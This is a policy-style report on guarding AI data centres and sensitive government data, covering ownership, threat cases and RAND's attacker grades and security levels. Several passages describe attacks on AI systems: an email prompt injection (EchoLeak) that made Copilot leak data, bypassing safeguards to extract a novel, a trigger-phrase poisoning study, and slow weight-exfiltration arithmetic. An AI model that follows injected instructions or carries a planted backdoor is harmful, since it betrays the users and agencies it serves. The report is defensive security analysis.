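# Guarding large AI computing facilities and sensitive government data: armed forces, operators and contractors

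## What is a large AI computing facility, and who guards it now?

An AI data centre is a facility built to train or run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. It has far more computing power, and uses far more electricity, than the ordinary data centres behind websites, banking and office software. Companies own most of the large ones and guard them with their own staff or hired firms. This arrangement dates from a time when the main worries were burglars and hackers. The same facilities are now used for a growing amount of government work, and in March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Whether soldiers or police should take over some of the guarding depends partly on what a site contains, who owns it, and which organisation is already responsible for each part of its security.

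### The facility and its size

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, published a draft description of these sites in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, which are chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, each with very fast memory close by. One kind of network joins the chips within a rack and another joins the racks, so the whole hall can work on a single model. The storage zone holds the models and the training data, much of it raw text, video and audio. Users and administrators come in through the access zone, which checks who they are and connects them to outside networks. Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, schedule jobs and watch for faults,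 so an intruder there could reach nearly everything else.

The computers are surrounded by the equipment that keeps them running: substations, back-up generators, chillers, pumps, and the industrial control systems that regulate power and cooling. A fence with gates and cameras usually encloses the site.

People in the industry give the size of a site in megawatts of electricity. A US executive order of July 2025 on faster permits requires a qualifying data centre to have more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI work, roughly the average draw of 80,000 American homes. The largest sites need several times that much. According to *Securing the Stack* (June 2026), a report by the American Security Project think tank, a change in workload at a single facility can make its demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts. The same report puts water use at about 110 million gallons a year for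 a medium-sized data centre and up to 5 million gallons a day for a larger one.

A data centre's power and water come from outside the site, so the operator's fence encloses only part of what the operator needs to protect. Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that an attack on a water system or a substation could take down the data centre that depends on it. The American Security Project found that most of the water systems serving the big clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff.

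### What is inside

Apart from the chips, the most valuable thing in an AI data centre may be the files containing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is very expensive, but anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying for it to be trained. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. While the model runs, copies of the weights are also held in the accelerators' memory, so protecting the storage zone alone is not enough.

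The United States protects sensitive government data under several sets of rules. Controlled unclassified information, such as tax records, personnel files and technical drawings of military equipment, is material that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy even though it is not classified. Classified information is material whose disclosure could harm national security. The government grades it by the expected harm as Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) or Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage), and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. The Atomic Energy Act separately governs information about nuclear weapon design.

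A national security system is a US government computer system that handles classified information or serves military or intelligence missions, including one that a contractor runs for an agency. The label applies to the system, whatever data is on it at the time. Routine payroll or logistics software does not count merely because a military service uses it. The label changes who writes the rules. NIST's standards govern ordinary federal systems but, as Guo and Tomlinson note in their draft, apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems expressly agree. A data centre that serves both a tax agency and an intelligence agency could therefore have to meet two sets of rules.

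### Physical, personnel and cyber security

Physical security uses fences, locks, cameras and guards to keep people, vehicles and objects away from the machines. Builders often treat it as a minor cost. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, put it at 5% or less of the construction budget at many data centres, and sometimes under 1% for major companies building at scale. The association represents firms that sell this equipment and would like the share to rise. A small share of a budget in the billions can still pay for a lot of security, so the figure is better evidence of builders' priorities than of how well a site would withstand an attack.

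Personnel security means deciding whom to trust with access and continuing to check them once they have it. It mainly guards against insiders, people with authorised access who misuse it or are exploited by someone else. Cyber security deals with intrusion through networks and software, including the software that runs the cooling.

A failure in one layer can undo the other two. In April 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, Montgomery (2026), a retired US rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described how North Korean operatives had got into large American companies by stealing identities and posing as IT workers. A company that hires such a person gives them a valid badge and password, so guards have no reason to stop them at the gate and their logins look ordinary on the network.

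Often no single organisation supplies all three layers. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, for example, a developer called Crusoe built the site, Oracle leases the buildings and runs the chips, and OpenAI uses them to train and run its models. OpenAI has the most to lose from a theft of weights, but two contracts separate it from whoever guards the front gate. Suppliers of cooling or building-management equipment may also have remote connections for maintenance. Because the division of labour can be unclear, *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to developers, recommends allocating security obligations by contract and working out at the planning stage which systems could communicate with outsiders, and with whom.

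NIST has also split the work. Its July draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a related project.

### Three kinds of protector

Public force means soldiers, police or guards employed by the state. The US National Security Agency has its own federal police force, which guards its headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland. Most commercial data centres have no public force on site and rely on local police to respond to calls. Police leaders have begun to notice the demands this could place on them. In *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a column for police readers, Goldenberg (2026) argued that chiefs and sheriffs need a part in the planning and help from the industry with training.

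In-house security consists of guards and cybersecurity staff employed by the company that runs the facility. For example, analysts in Google's Threat Intelligence Group track state-backed hackers and help defend Google's systems.

Contract security covers the guards, cloud providers and cybersecurity firms that an operator or agency hires for protection. Allied Universal, one of the world's largest guarding companies, sells its services to data centre operators. Governments also hire private guards. The US Federal Protective Service staffs the entrances of federal buildings largely with guards from private firms.

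The last two kinds differ in an important way, although people often call both "private security". An operator can retrain, reassign or dismiss its own guards, but it has only the powers over a contractor's guards that the contract gives it, and the contractor has its own profit margin to protect. Whether security is in-house or contract also depends on whose property is at stake. Microsoft's security engineers are in-house security for Microsoft when they protect its cloud, but they are contract security for a government department that keeps its files there, and the department cannot give them orders.

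### Who owns the site, and who is responsible by default

On a fully commercial site, the operator is responsible for security inside the fence and decides how much to spend on it, subject to the demands of its customers and insurers. Federal law adds little. The American Security Project found no federal requirement for background checks or clearances simply for having access to an AI data centre, though anyone handling classified work needs a clearance wherever they do it. It also found no legal framework defining what security the US government owes American-owned sites overseas, so the operator and the host country have to arrange it themselves.

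Montgomery told Congress that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the data centre market. His source is a ranking of cloud providers, so the figure is probably a better measure of cloud service sales than of who owns the buildings. Even so, much of what agencies and companies run depends on these three firms' security decisions.

The second arrangement is a government region of a commercial cloud, a part of the provider's network set aside for public-sector customers. Amazon's GovCloud, which opened in 2011, is an example. The provider guards the buildings and maintains the hardware, while the agency controls its own accounts, settings and data. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses and authorises commercial cloud services for federal use, sets physical and cyber requirements for the provider. Under federal law, the head of an agency remains responsible for protecting information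 that a contractor holds for the agency. Classified work goes into separate regions that are cut off from the internet. Amazon opened the first of these for US intelligence agencies in 2014.

A company may also build a private data centre on leased public land. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for such projects, including Idaho National Laboratory and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the Air Force has offered land on military bases. Usually the company protects its own buildings, and the landlord agency's guards help protect them only if the plot lies behind the agency's gates or the lease gives the guards a role.

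Contractors run some government laboratories. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for example, belongs to the Department of Energy and houses El Capitan, a supercomputer for nuclear weapons research. A private consortium, Lawrence Livermore National Security, manages the laboratory, and its armed guards work for the consortium, not the government. The department sets the security rules and checks that the consortium follows them.

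### Official status

Governments keep lists of critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country, and listed systems get official attention and help. As of August 2026, the United States had 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and data centres did not have their own, according to Johnson (2026), *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The policy may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) cited media reports that a new framework was under consideration, and in late November the administration announced a coordinated federal effort in the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

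Accounts differ on what the missing sector means in practice. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the April hearing, complained that the present framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" (ClearanceJobs, *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Montgomery explained at the same hearing that data centres fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looks after both. The American Security Project's claim that no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre therefore seems too strong. But Montgomery complained that CISA cannot do the job properly. By its own assessment, 40% of its posts in key mission areas were vacant, and the latest budget proposal would cut its funding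 by another $707 million. A new sector would make responsibility clearer without filling the vacant posts.

The advocates also disagree on what to designate. The American Security Project wants a seventeenth sector for AI data centres above the 100-megawatt threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a much broader "AI sector" that includes chips, model weights and the companies that develop models. The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2026, would instead give the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to identify which data centres to treat as critical infrastructure.

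The benefits Johnson lists for a designated sector include threat intelligence, security software and help responding to incidents, often free of charge. Armed protection is not on the list, so an operator that gained the status would still have to find its own guards.

The United Kingdom moved earlier, on 12 September 2024, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that data centres would become critical national infrastructure, with government support during "critical incidents" (ITPro, *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure*, 2024). Britain treats them as a separate sector. According to MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label*, every witness at the April hearing in Washington agreed, when a congressman asked, that the United States should copy the British designations.

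## Why do these facilities and the data in them need protection?

Attacks on an AI data centre can do three kinds of harm. Theft means copying data or carrying off equipment. Sabotage means damaging the machines or tampering with a model so that it gives wrong answers. Loss of service means the site stops working and customers cannot use the programs or data they keep there. A single attack may do more than one of these, but different attackers want different things. For example, a spy copying files would usually prefer the site to keep running.

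### Theft of models, methods and chips

Model weights attract thieves because they contain the results of the expensive work of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To use stolen weights, a thief needs hardware and some knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND estimates that running the model then costs less than half a cent for every 750 words or so.

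A rival company could use stolen weights to catch up with the developer, and a foreign intelligence service might want the weights of a model that is good at hacking. The public also loses some protection when weights are stolen, because a developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts only while it controls the machines that run the model.

RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks seem to have started with authorised access, so better guards at a data centre would not have prevented them.

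The methods behind a model can be worth as much as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Three years of progress at that rate cuts the computing needed by a factor of more than 20. A competitor short of chips would gain a great deal from obtaining three years of such advances.

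Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few servers, but a training technique may fit into a sentence and is also found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways of stealing methods. The specialists they consulted thought that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit staff and sloppy procedures, for instance by listening to a researcher talk too freely at a conference.

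At least one insider has been convicted of stealing information about these facilities. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. As an employee with a genuine badge, Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputing centres while secretly working with technology companies in China.

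The chips are also worth stealing, particularly for buyers whom US export controls shut out of the market. The Brookings paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors are small enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, which is the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. Fences, searches and guards work best against this kind of theft.

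Foreign intelligence services are the most interested in government data, but criminals can also sell tax and identity records. The damage from a leak is often permanent, because officials cannot replace their fingerprints or medical history the way a company can train another model.

### New ways for government data to leak

An agency that puts its records into an AI system creates routes by which they can escape without anyone entering the building.

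One way data can leak is through the model itself, because models memorise some of the text they learn from and can repeat it when prompted in the right way. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a well-known book and asked them to continue it. After the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced about 4% before it refused to continue.

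Models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears once in their training data. A bestseller is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet. A model would probably not reproduce a single tax return from a large training set, but details that recur across many forms are at more risk. Nobody can inspect a model's weights and certify that they contain no secrets, so an agency that trains a model on sensitive records should treat the weights as sensitive too.

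Stored prompts and outputs can be exposed in simpler ways. Most AI services log what users type and what the model replies. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left open to the internet a database containing more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Officials can also send material to the wrong service. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting head of CISA, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were not classified, but they had left the government's systems.

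A supplier that promises to delete logs may still have to keep them. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, so an organisation's type of contract affected whether its chats had to be kept.

Many organisations also connect a model to their email and document stores. When a user asks a question, the software searches them and adds relevant passages to the prompt. If an outsider wrote one of those passages, the model may follow instructions hidden in it. Researchers at Aim Security showed in June 2025 that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal information to an attacker without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak, and said no customers were affected.

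Ordinary bugs can also bypass access rules. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot had been summarising emails labelled confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent this. The emails came from users' own drafts and sent folders, so the bug did not expose them to strangers. But a confidentiality label protects a document only if every program that reads the document follows the label's restrictions.

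Finally, AI gives governments a reason to put many agencies' records in one place, since a model can answer broader questions when it can search all of them. A US executive order of March 2025 required agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. An intruder who breaks into a combined store gets all the records at once, and together they may disclose more than they did separately. For this reason, US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something new.

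AI has made such combinations easier to exploit. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can match anonymous online accounts to real people. In the best result, the system identified 68% of the people, and about 90% of its matches were correct. The best method without a language model identified almost nobody at that accuracy. The test used online posts, but an intruder could apply the same technique to personnel, travel and health records with the names removed.

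### Sabotage and tampering

Brookings lists covert access among the threats to AI data centres, because an intruder who stays hidden can watch or manipulate the systems inside. A hostile state would be the most likely intruder. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector, meaning that a system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. If someone altered one of those systems, officials might make bad decisions for months before they found out.

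Tampering with a small amount of training data may be enough to change how a model behaves. Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included some poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents made models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

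Gibberish is easy to notice, and the models were small by current standards. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would teach a large model to approve false invoices or write insecure code. But an insider with access to the storage zone would need to alter only a tiny part of the data to try this.

Saboteurs can also attack the machinery around the computers. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that operators give too little attention to cooling, fire suppression and door controls, and that an attacker who took control of these could shut down the servers. The American Security Project says operators buy much of this equipment from a few vendors whose supply chains are hard to trace.

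The best evidence of preparation for sabotage comes from utilities. In February 2024 CISA reported that a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them if war broke out over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 victims. The group spent ten months inside the network of the power and water utility in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. In November 2023 hackers from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) forced a Pennsylvania water system to switch to manual operation. Many data centres depend on utilities like these, although neither victim ran data centres itself.

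### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Wartime enemies, extortionists and anyone who wants a site gone can benefit from disrupting its service. The best-documented case began early on 1 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel started attacking Iran. Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it.

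In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, AWS described "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". The fire department then shut off both the power and the back-up generators while it put out the flames, so the generators could not replace the lost power. AWS later reported structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from the firefighting. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), the affected customers included banks and government bodies.

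AWS had designed its network to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", each with its own data centres, so that one can take over from another. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report, explained that the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, which keeps data moving quickly between them. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but an air force can easily hit sites that far apart, and the strikes put two of the three zones in the UAE out of action. Chan also pointed out that AWS's guards, fences, cameras and alarms were meant to keep out intruders and could not stop an attack from the air.

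On 3 March Chan described the disruption as localised and limited, and AWS was reporting progress with repairs in the UAE. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain.

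Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. The only reliable protection for a customer's data was a copy stored in another region before the attack.

Iran's stated reason was ambiguous. The state-controlled Fars News Agency said Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The American Security Project thinks this means Iran wanted to find out whether the site did military work. Brookings reads it as an accusation that the site did such work, which seems more natural because bombing a site is not a good way to find out what it does. The US military does use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it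 has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

On 11 March a news outlet linked to the IRGC published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists six IBM sites, five each for AWS and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Nvidia mainly designs chips and Palantir sells software, so Iran was threatening the American technology industry generally, not just its data centres.

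That same day, a strike in Tehran hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army. The strike disrupted their pay and, for a time, the bank's online services. Data centres on both sides had come under attack within two weeks.

In July, Iranian state-linked media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data site in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's region there had been offline since April, so the claim is hard to check from service records. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

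### Data centres in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Armies had attacked data centres before 2026. Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022. Such attacks became much more common this year. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), an article by CEOBS, a British charity that studies war damage, cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks by 17 October.

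Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September cut off internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Ukraine responded with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search and cloud company, in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Its drones also hit a site in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, on 14 October, and one in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

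Yandex coped fairly well at first. After the Sasovo strike it moved work to its other sites, although *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that its network connectivity fell to around 70% of normal. The company had rehearsed losing one data centre but had not prepared to lose three in four days, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Banking, shopping, navigation and taxi services failed across Russia, and some courts postponed hearings. Most experts the news agency consulted expected repairs to take months or years.

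These strikes damaged the data centres that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, two of them at Sasovo. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which are hard for Russia to replace because of export controls, according to the think tank article *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations). The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian AI companies were already short of chips and electricity.

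A large data centre is an easy target from the air because it is too big to hide and cannot move. A drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to the equipment inside. Armed forces may or may not be able to do much about this, but a private guard force plainly cannot.

### Attacks outside war zones

There is much less evidence of physical attacks in peacetime. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an AWS data centre in Virginia. He had tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data centre. The attack took place some way from any facility, so a site's guards would not have been protecting the official.

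Lithuanian police investigated an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius in October 2026, and the prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the real target was probably Starlink satellite internet equipment stored there.

The American Security Project says that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment at data centres. It gives no place or date for these attacks, so the claim is weaker evidence than a case that has been through court.

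Warnings from the industry call for even more caution. A senior executive at Salute, which sells guards and other services to data centre operators, told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in enquiries about security. In one survey, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. Worry is evidently growing, but neither enquiries nor survey answers measure how many attacks occur. The United States does not require operators to report break-ins, so the public record probably misses some.

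### RAND's attackers and attack routes

RAND gives a more systematic account of the theft of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC) according to the resources behind a single operation.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
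| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

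The grades are points on a continuous scale. OC3 covers attackers as different as a disgruntled engineer and a large criminal gang. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five grades.

The researchers then listed 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways into isolated networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The researchers generally listed a method only if it had a known real-world example or the backing of several experts.

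Only seven of the 38 routes are physical, ranging from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Another five involve people, for example through bribery, extortion or placing a spy in a job. Guards at the gate can help against most of the physical routes but can do very little about the rest. They still matter, because a thief will use whichever route is open, but a company with excellent guards could still be easy to rob by other routes.

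The experts also scored how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. Eight routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed far more about physical, supply-chain and human methods and about what the most capable states can do, though they agreed that insiders were a serious risk. RAND suspects its estimates may be too low because governments rarely reveal the most advanced operations they discover.

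### Cheaper intrusions

RAND published its grades in 2024, when a difficult intrusion needed a skilled team. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results that cast doubt on whether one is still needed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* describes a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a hardened, simulated company network where the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

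The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No defenders were watching the network or responding, whereas a well-run data centre has people looking for intruders. The models did not refuse to help, because the institute had switched off the safeguards that should make them refuse such work for an ordinary customer. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

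Even so, progress has been fast. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. Each run costs $168, which would be within the budget of RAND's amateurs, who could not have attempted anything like it by themselves two years ago.

The main thing amateurs lack is a version of the model without safeguards. Stolen weights would give them one, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The theft of one very capable model could therefore lead to many more break-ins, including at data centres.

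### How long it takes to steal a model

The files are big, but not big enough to be safe. Take the earlier example of a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes. Network engineers measure speed in bits, and there are eight bits in a byte:

2 trillion bytes × 8 = 16 trillion bits

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

An intruder with full use of a 10-gigabit connection, which is modest for a data centre, could copy the whole model in less than half an hour without the guards at the gate seeing anything. Bag searches are still worth doing because they might catch an employee carrying the same files out on a drive, but they don't prevent theft over the network.

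RAND argues that large files make theft easier to monitor or prevent, and a sudden transfer of 2 terabytes to an unknown address should set off an alarm. But a patient thief could spread the transfer over 30 days, which would require only about 6 megabits per second, roughly as much as one high-definition video stream. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two, which often reduces quality only slightly, would halve that rate. Stopping such a thief depends on limits and monitoring inside the network, which cybersecurity staff handle.

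### Is theft worth less now that good models are free?

Some people doubt that weights still deserve so much protection, because a would-be thief could soon get a similar model for free or imitate the original without stealing it. Several developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the leading models by only about three months on average. A competitor can also use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

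The objection is partly right. Guarding copies of a model that its developer has published is pointless, as RAND acknowledges, and keeping any one model secret becomes less valuable as others catch up. A developer with a limited security budget should spend it on protecting its newest models.

But distillation is a poor substitute for stealing a model. The copy learns only from the answers its maker collects, and usually ends up weaker than the original. Distillation also works only on models that the distiller can query, and it takes a very large number of requests, which the developer can notice and block, as Anthropic's accusation shows. A thief gets the exact model, possibly before its release. RAND counts distillation as one of its 38 routes, so its spread is a reason to watch customers' accounts more closely while still guarding the servers.

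A lead of a few months can also matter a lot. Between April and December, AI models tested by the UK AI Security Institute went from a first success against a small, weakly defended network to repeated success against the Institute's hardest one. During such a lead, defenders with access to the better model can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable, but they would lose that time if the model were stolen.

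Free models also do not reduce the value of government records, or the damage that a poisoned model or a fire would cause. They may even add to the sensitive material that needs guarding. If an agency trains a public open-weight model further on its own files, the new model may contain memorised secrets. Those secrets may still matter long after the model is out of date.

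## What would adequate protection require?

The protection a site needs depends on which attackers its operator wants to stop. RAND (2024) defines five security levels, each of which is meant to stop a more capable grade of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it. The scale covers only the theft of model weights, so a site could reach the highest level, SL5, and still be vulnerable to a drone strike.

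### RAND's five security levels

SL1 should stop amateurs. A company can meet most of its requirements by using a large cloud provider, keeping its software up to date, requiring a second proof of identity at login and giving employees access only to what their jobs require. For physical security, RAND's recommendations rely on the cloud provider's existing measures.

A company at SL2 should also be able to stop professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. It keeps the weights on servers and off employees' laptops, tracks the copies, encrypts them and hires outsiders to test its defences. Guards at the data centre admit only authorised people and log visitors. These measures do not deal with insiders, even though RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at this level.

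SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled staff. Employees work with the model through software that makes the model's files hard to copy, and the most sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Guards sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices, and hired testers try to break into both the building and the network. RAND also expects the company to follow NIST's SP 800-171, the rules for contractors, including defence suppliers, that hold controlled unclassified information.

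SL4 is meant to protect against routine operations by leading state hacking services, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. RAND assumes these attackers know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so the company has to build its most important protections into hardware. For example, it physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. It also uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the machine's own administrators even while working on it. The company adds guards, who stop anyone from bringing devices near these machines, and vets its investors.

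SL5 is meant to protect against the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. The weights sit on a completely separate network except when customers are using the model, everyone who enters is supervised, and executives get personal protection. RAND wants safeguards equivalent to those for the most closely held Top Secret material. But it defines an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

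RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each step, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has an even chance of getting past any one layer, the chance of getting past all of them is 1 in 4 with two layers, 1 in 16 with four and 1 in 256 with eight. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, the attacker only needs to take over that account.

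The specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and a company that followed them fully could still have its weights stolen.

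### Where AI companies stand

Nobody outside the AI companies can say with much confidence which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3, but acknowledged that no company had said so publicly. The task force, a non-profit group, works with security staff at several of these companies, so her estimate is better informed than an outsider's guess. The talk is undated, so the estimate may be out of date. In July 2026 RAND said only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of a similar scale for research secrets.

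If Thiergart is right, the leading companies can keep out opportunists but may still lose a model to a determined insider, and they are far from being able to stop a state.

In 2025, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, examined some AI companies' written security promises in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company's real security may be better than its promises, and its policies may have changed since. Anthropic cites the attackers RAND describes when it explains why it is working on confidential computing, but that explanation describes an aim and does not state what security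 level the company has reached.

### What existing standards leave out

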